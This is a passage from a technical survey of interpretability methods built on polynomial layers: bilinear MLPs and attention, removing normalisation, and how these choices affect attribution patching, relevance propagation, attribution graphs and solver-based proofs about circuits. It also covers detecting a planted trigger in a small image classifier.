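In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, the bilinear MLP performed better than GELU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in six-layer models of about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories. ReGLU in the table is a gated MLP with ReLU in the gate.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after equal passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
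| Loss after equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needs about 6% less data to reach the same loss, but each step takes longer, so its advantage almost disappears when training time is equal. The slowdown depends on the software, and a faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore the advantage.

An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear MLPs. SiLU is the function $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function becomes $z/2$, which makes a SwiGLU MLP bilinear. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while lowering $\beta$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens. They then trained it for another 280 million tokens.

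The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control fine-tuned on the same data without the change, or about 5% higher in perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The whole conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training. The model can therefore work without SiLU's curve after a little retraining. As with the norm-free GPT-2 models, though, an explanation of the new version may not hold for the original.

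### Making attention polynomial as well

A bilinear MLP computes a polynomial, a sum of products of its inputs, but attention still contains a softmax. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, replaces the softmax with a product of two scores. Each token has two queries, $q$ and $q'$, and two keys, $k$ and $k'$. The output for token $t$ is

$$\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)(q'_t\cdot k'_s)\,v_s$$

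where $v_s$ is the value vector from token $s$. Queries, keys and values are all linear in the layer's input, so each term multiplies five of them together and the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. The attention weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, varying the MLP and the attention, and measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Models with bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs needed about the same amount. A model with both a bilinear MLP and bilinear attention needed about 4% more.

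These results call for caution, partly because the second set of queries and keys gave the bilinear attention models about 10% more parameters. Models of GPT-2 Small's size also did much worse with the polynomial design, which Riggs attributes to training settings that other people had tuned for softmax attention at that size. Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

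Bilinear attention can need less computation than softmax attention for long texts. Softmax attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Without the softmax, the same sums can be rearranged so that computation grows in proportion to length. For heads of width 128, this saves computation above about 16,000 tokens. However, bilinear attention's matrix of attention weights can have a rank of at most 128², or 16,384, a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

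### The growth in degree

A network made of simple polynomial layers may not itself be simple. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so three layers can produce products of eight inputs. With 512 inputs, there are about 131,000 products of two inputs but about $10^{17}$ products of eight. In a transformer with bilinear attention and MLPs, each block multiplies the degree by 10, so twelve blocks would reach a degree of $10^{12}$, with far too many terms to list. According to comments under Riggs's post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different degree in 2022, but the number of terms grew too fast.

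However, a trained network may use few of the possible interactions. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained networks of stacked bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs. Their decomposition ranks the directions in each layer, taking all the layers into account. In a three-layer network, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the weight in the first two layers, so those layers were mostly linear and most of the multiplication happened in the third.

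That network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a similar network with ReLU and 23% for a purely linear one. The gap to ReLU was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth from one to four layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complicated interactions between layers, so the simple structure they found may not appear in a language model.

Another reply is that some questions can be answered without expanding the polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of two polynomial networks to calculate how similar the networks are. The measure is the cosine similarity of their outputs, averaged over normally distributed inputs. It equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. The calculation goes through the networks one layer at a time without building the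 full tensor, so it needs only the layers' weights, whose number grows in proportion to depth.

To test the measure, they trained a one-layer classifier on house numbers and then taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. It did so 96% of the time, but its accuracy on normal images did not reveal the change. They scored several measures by how sharply each separated versions of the model from before and after the change.

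| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Similarity calculated from the polynomial | 0.24 |
| The same, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing about the diamond. Someone without this knowledge can use the polynomial measure to detect that something about "9" has changed, but they need an earlier version of the model for comparison, and the measure doesn't identify the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also used the measure to follow the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. They acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding which components cause them.

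### The remaining normalisation layers

RMSNorm doesn't change the eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer without biases, because dividing the input by its root mean square $\sigma$ divides every term of the output by $\sigma^2$. RMSNorm is a problem across several layers, because each $\sigma$ depends on everything in the residual stream, so the model as a whole is no longer a polynomial.

Dooms and colleagues avoided this by dividing by an average over many examples, which they could fold into the weights after training. Riggs kept RMSNorm and says, without giving details, that it can be expressed in the same tensor form. Riggs also normalises the queries and keys, which can't be expressed that way. Fine-tuning might remove normalisation from a bilinear transformer as it did from GPT-2, though this could be harder because doubling the input to a bilinear MLP quadruples its output. But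 Kanavalau and colleagues succeeded with SwiGLU models of up to 30 million parameters, whose MLP outputs grow in a similar way when inputs are large.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which expresses a whole standard transformer, including normalisation, as a single linear operator without changing the model. Unlike a bilinear layer's tensor, which is the same for all inputs, this operator is different for each input, so it describes the computation for only one input at a time.

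### From a readable layer to a readable model

An exact formula for a layer is only useful if people can understand its parts. Pearce and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that each eigenvector has a single meaning. Eigenvectors of the same matrix must be perpendicular, but if the superposition hypothesis is right, a model's features generally are not. When many eigenvalues are large, the eigenvectors may therefore mix several features. Pearce and colleagues suggest decomposing the tensor into directions that need not be perpendicular, but leave this for later work.

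*Reading Why* (2026) offers some evidence that making an entire model polynomial improves explanations of its answers. It tests how well a standard attribution method identifies the words behind each answer from a text classifier with bilinear MLPs and polynomial attention. The polynomial model was 79.0% accurate, and a version with GELU MLPs was 77.1% accurate. The word ranked most important changed the answer in 45% of test pairs in the polynomial model, compared with 27% in the GELU version. The five words ranked least important changed it in 2% of pairs in the polynomial model and 11% in the GELU version. Agreement with human annotators was also higher for the polynomial model, at 0.53 compared with 0.46.

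In the polynomial model, unlike in the GELU model, the words' contributions add up exactly to the model's score. The comparison covers one small classifier, so it provides little evidence about language models, but it measures the quality of explanations directly and shows no loss of accuracy.

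## What simplified layers do for attribution, circuit tracing and verification

Most researchers who want to explain a model leave its normalisation layers in place and simplify only the calculation they use to explain it. They run the model on a prompt, record the normalisation scale for every token at every layer, and treat those scales as constants. With the scales frozen, each normalisation layer is linear, so the contributions of earlier components can be calculated separately and added. But changing a component's output would also change the real scale, so a calculation with frozen scales can incorrectly predict what the model would do without that component.

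### Direct logit attribution and direct effects

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a word's logit, apart from any influence on later layers. Let $r$ be the final residual stream vector, $c$ the part of it that the component wrote, and $u$ the word's row of the unembedding. For a model with RMSNorm, with the gain folded into $u$ and $\sigma$ for the normalisation scale, the estimate is

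$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{u\cdot c}{\sigma(r)}$$

The component's direct effect is the logit with the component minus the logit without it, when every other component's output stays the same:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{u\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Suppose $r$ is (3, 4), the component wrote (3, 0), and $u$ is (0, 1). The scale is 3.54, so the logit is 4/3.54 = 1.13. The component wrote nothing in the direction of $u$, so its attribution is 0. But without the component, the vector is (0, 4), the scale falls to 2.83 and the logit rises to 1.41. The component's direct effect is therefore −0.28.

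Another common estimate multiplies what a component wrote by the gradient of the logit. The table compares the three estimates when a second component wrote the (0, 4).

| Method | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Direct effect | −0.28 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times output | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution is the only one of these methods whose values add up to the actual logit, but it incorrectly predicts the effect of removing the first component. The gradient values sum to zero because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the logit.

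The error in direct logit attribution has a simple formula:

$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = u\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)$$

The first factor depends on everything the other components wrote, so the error can be large even when the scale hardly changes. Suppose an attention head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long. The head raises the scale by only 0.5%. But if the rest of the stream alone would give the word a logit of 15, the larger scale lowers that logit by about 0.07, which matters if the head's own contribution is 0.2.

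Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the correct token's logit on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). After ordinary fine-tuning it was 58%, but the interval was wide enough that the increase may not be real. In the norm-free version it was 0%, as the formula implies, because the scale no longer changes.

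An error of half the effect is large, but it may overstate the problem for some uses. Shifting every logit by the same amount changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between two logits, which researchers often study. Errors in that difference could therefore be smaller, but the comparison didn't test this.

It is also possible to compute direct effects in the original GPT-2 without changing the model, by repeating only the final normalisation and the unembedding for each component, but these effects don't add up to the logit. In the norm-free model, the direct effects do add up to the logit, but they are effects in that model rather than in the original. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using the norm-free model as a stand-in for the original, because the two have similar but not identical internals.

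### Attribution patching

Activation patching captures the effects a component has through later layers, which direct effects leave out. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and lets the rest of the second run continue. In a task called indirect object identification, for example, the first prompt might be "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the correct next word is "Anna". The second prompt has "Anna gave" instead, so the correct next word is "Tom". If copying an activation moves the prediction from "Tom" towards "Anna", the activation carries information about who receives the ball.

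Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}})$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $f$ is the difference between the two names' logits, and the gradient comes from the second run. The estimate is exact if everything after the activation is linear.

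Normalisation seemed a likely cause of attribution patching's errors. If patching replaces the vector (3, 4) with (−3, −4), RMSNorm's output reverses, but the gradient along (3, 4) is zero, so attribution patching estimates no change. Baroni and colleagues therefore expected the method to work better in norm-free models. They tested this on 480 indirect-object prompts, patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where the estimates are known to be poor.

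Removing normalisation did not reduce the error. The improvement at each layer, measured as the fine-tuned control's total absolute error minus the norm-free model's, averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The patterns of results were also very similar in the original, fine-tuned and norm-free models. This is some evidence, from only one task, that the three models handle the task in similar ways.

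The remaining errors must come from other nonlinear parts of the model. A GELU neuron with an input of −3 has a gradient close to zero. If patching changes the input to 3, the estimated change in the neuron's output is −0.07, while the real change is 3. Attention has the same problem. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in its scores have almost no effect, so the gradient-based estimate misses the effect of a large change that would move the attention elsewhere. Baroni and colleagues didn't test whether GELU or attention causes more of the error.

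### Relevance propagation

Some researchers replace the gradient with a different backward calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an output, such as a logit, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules that keep the total constant. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that multiplying inputs by gradients does not keep the total constant through attention and LayerNorm. It proposed treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants during the backward calculation. In the earlier example, this changes the gradient row (−0.41 and 0.41) into the attribution row (0 and 1.13).

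Activation functions also need a rule. GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, and the usual rule holds $\Phi(z)$ constant, which replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a line from the origin to the current point. At $z = -1$, GELU's gradient is −0.083, so the estimated effect of raising the input to 1 is −0.17. The rule's slope is 0.159, which gives an estimate of 0.32. The real change is 1, so the rule's estimate is still far off but has the right sign. Because most inputs to activation functions are negative, using the rule instead of the gradient could make a considerable difference.

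Early versions of relevance propagation for transformers left out the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP, a 2024 method from Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, covers the whole network and passes relevance through the attention weights instead of freezing them. Newer methods still use the rule for normalisation. For example, *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, freezes the divisor and stops the calculation if any normalisation layer that computes statistics from its input runs without the rule.

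Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used these rules to improve attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation, which requires no extra computation. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts.

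| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

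The improvement was large for MLP outputs but usually small for attention outputs, where the correlation in GPT-2 Small fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so estimates that were all double the true values would still score 1. The results were much weaker for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. Gating and RMSNorm can't fully explain this, because Qwen2 0.5B has both.

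Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention here, so in GPT-2 the gains must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. In a norm-free model, the ordinary gradient already treats the scale as constant, and Baroni and colleagues found that this alone didn't help. Together, these results suggest that GELU causes much of the error. But the studies used different prompts and measures, and neither tested the activation rule separately. Running RelP on the norm-free GPT-2 would test this directly.

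### Testing circuits on the original model

A simplified calculation can be useful even if it misdescribes the model, provided that researchers use it only to choose which parts to study and then test those parts in the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit (a small set of components responsible for a behaviour) that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

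In the backward calculation, Arora and colleagues treated RMSNorm's scale, the attention weights and SiLU's multiplying factor, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, as constants. They needed another rule for the products in gated MLPs. If a hidden unit multiplies 3 by 2, multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 for both, a total of 12, but the unit's output is 6. They halved each result to 3 so that the total matches the output.

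They ranked the neurons this way using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested them on 40 more by replacing the activations of all the other MLP neurons in the original model with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference between the singular and plural verbs' logits, and removing them instead eliminated nearly all of it. This test doesn't depend on the frozen values being right, because the original model's normalisation, attention and SiLU all respond to the ablation. It is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, although agreement in template sentences is a simple task.

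The choice of calculation can strongly affect the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts' inputs, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each method's circuit for a task consisted of the attention heads and MLPs that it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples.

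For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. For most tasks, ablating a circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, so this test doesn't show that one circuit is correct and the other wrong.

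Circuits made of individual neurons had a different weakness, in that they varied greatly between examples. With either method, typically only 4% to 5% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected for at least half of the others. Arora and colleagues found one small set of neurons that worked for all their sentences, possibly because the sentences followed a few fixed templates.

### Attribution graphs

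Freezing scales makes normalisation linear but doesn't make MLP neurons easy to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed both the nonlinearity of normalisation and the difficulty of interpreting neurons. They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. It has many more hidden units than an MLP, but training encourages nearly all of them to be zero on any given token. Researchers treat these units as features, as they do the directions from sparse autoencoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

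An attribution graph describes how the features interact on one prompt. The method has four main steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. At each layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention weights, scales and error terms at their recorded values. The input to each feature's activation function is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and token embeddings, plus a constant.
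4. Draw an arrow for each contribution, and remove those with little influence on the output.

With the error terms in place, the substitute reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the features are a good explanation. If the error terms are large, much of the computation remains unexplained. Arora and colleagues give this as a reason for working with the original neurons, which need no error terms.

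Each arrow is also calculated as if the scales stay fixed. Suppose a feature's inputs are divided by a scale of 4, after which an earlier feature contributes 0.4 and everything else contributes 3. According to the graph, removing the earlier feature would lower the total input from 3.4 to 3. But if the removal also lowers the scale to 3.5, the other contributions grow to 3.43, so the input rises slightly. For the same reason, such a graph would leave out most of an entropy neuron's effect.

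Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a method called ACC++ to look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, without needing a substitute model.

*Circuit Tracing* applies the method to an 18-layer language model, and Anthropic later released software for open models. Users of the *circuit-tracer* library can check the arrows in an attribution graph by setting a feature to any value and seeing how the output changes. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model took.

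### A linear map for one prompt

Researchers can freeze enough of a model to make its entire calculation linear for one prompt. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the gates in the MLPs. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the model's output vector becomes

$$y = J_1e_1 + J_2e_2 + \dots + J_ne_n$$

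where each $J_t$ is a matrix that software can compute from gradients in the frozen model. For two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the typical difference from the real output was about a millionth of the output's own variation. The same calculation with ordinary gradients did not reproduce the output.

At $z = 2$, SiLU multiplies its input by 0.881, giving 1.76. Freezing this factor at 0.881 gives a linear function that matches SiLU exactly at that point. But at $z = -2$, the frozen function gives −1.76, while SiLU gives −0.24. Even when $z$ rises only from 2 to 2.1, SiLU's output rises by 0.109 and the frozen function's by 0.088. The ordinary gradient at $z = 2$ is 1.09, which predicts that small change almost exactly, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of the actual output of 1.76.

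An exact match on one input is also weak evidence that a linear map describes how the model works. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$, regardless of how the network computed $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and the values it computed. Establishing whether they explain its behaviour requires further tests, such as changing a direction identified from the matrices and rerunning the original model.

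### Cheaper derivatives with Dynamic Tanh

An elementwise substitute for normalisation can make gradients easier to compute while keeping the model nonlinear. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) wanted sparse autoencoders whose features interact as little as possible across an MLP. One way to encourage this is to penalise every derivative of a later feature with respect to an earlier one. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix, which training has to compute repeatedly.

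With LayerNorm, every output entry depends on every input entry, which adds a large intermediate term to the calculation. Fillingham and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they fine-tuned their model to use DyT instead. Since DyT handles each entry separately, its own Jacobian has nonzero numbers only on the diagonal. The change may not have been necessary. If $y$ is LayerNorm's output before the gain and bias, its Jacobian (ignoring the tiny constant under the square root) is

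$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(I - \tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \tfrac1d yy^\top\Big)$$

The last two terms are products of single vectors, so software could apply them without ever building the full matrix.

The model had 216,000 parameters and was trained on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. Penalising the derivatives reduced the measured interactions between features by 8.5% overall across its four MLPs, but increased them in the first and last layers. Another experiment used GPT-2 Small, but with a different kind of autoencoder. It is unclear whether the approach would help explain a larger model that keeps LayerNorm.

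### Proving facts about a circuit

Simplified layers also make it possible to prove statements about part of a model. Neel Somani attempts this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026, revised July) using a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. Solvers work best with linear and piecewise linear functions, so LayerNorm is harder for them because it involves division and a square root.

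Somani therefore trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size with sparsemax in place of softmax and LeakyReLU in place of GELU. Sparsemax is piecewise linear and can give a token exactly zero attention. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Removing all 25 LayerNorms afterwards raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. A standard model trained in the same way had a loss of 3.1340, so the changes together raised the loss by 0.072. Most of this increase came from sparsemax.

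Without a final normalisation layer, there is a simple formula for how much the final residual vector can change before the model's choice between candidate words changes. Let $r$ be that vector, $y$ the chosen word, and $u_t$ and $b_t$ the unembedding row and constant for word $t$. If no entry of $r$ changes by more than $\epsilon$, the choice is certain to stay the same when $\epsilon$ is below

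$$\rho = \min_{t\ne y}\frac{(u_y-u_t)\cdot r + b_y - b_t}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the chosen word's lead over word $t$, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $u_y - u_t$. For example, if $u_y - u_t$ is (2, −1, 1) and the lead is 0.08, the worst change lowers the first and third entries by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$. This reduces the lead by $4\epsilon$, so $\rho$ is $0.08/4 = 0.02$.

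A final RMSNorm wouldn't necessarily prevent this calculation. If the model had no biases, the same formula would hold, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Somani compared the norm-free approach with BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm. In one small model with BandNorm, the solver was inconclusive on half the inputs, while a norm-free version passed on all of them. Removing the earlier normalisation layers is probably more important, because Somani's method uses exact fractions, which generally can't represent the square roots that those layers compute.

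Somani first tried to find a small circuit in the trained model that closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Two earlier versions gave the right answer on all 256 new test prompts. The final circuit, with 17 connections, got one of 512 new prompts wrong, and a proof must hold for every prompt. On a similar task with brackets, the model needed all 144 attention heads to get every prompt right.

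Somani then built a circuit that would pass. Simple programs, which choose where to attend from the tokens and their positions, replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads. Further training adjusted only those heads' value and output matrices and left everything else unchanged. The final circuit uses one of the two heads and has three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the head, and from the head to the logits. For a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four statements about it:

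- The circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changing the parts of a prompt that shouldn't matter never changes the choice, as long as the new prompt is also in the set.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Changing each entry of the final residual vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice. The smallest value of $\rho$ was 0.0151 and the median was 0.0226.

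The whole check took 67 seconds. The proofs cover only the choice between two quotation marks on these prompts, and Somani found that the circuit fails on an input outside this set. The fourth statement concerns changes to an internal vector, so it doesn't guarantee that the circuit would still work if the prompts were worded differently.

Somani says explicitly that the verified circuit belongs to the modified model. Ablating the two selected heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, both in the norm-free model before the programs were installed and after the final training. The model therefore has another route that produces the right answer on 98% of these prompts, and the proofs don't describe it.
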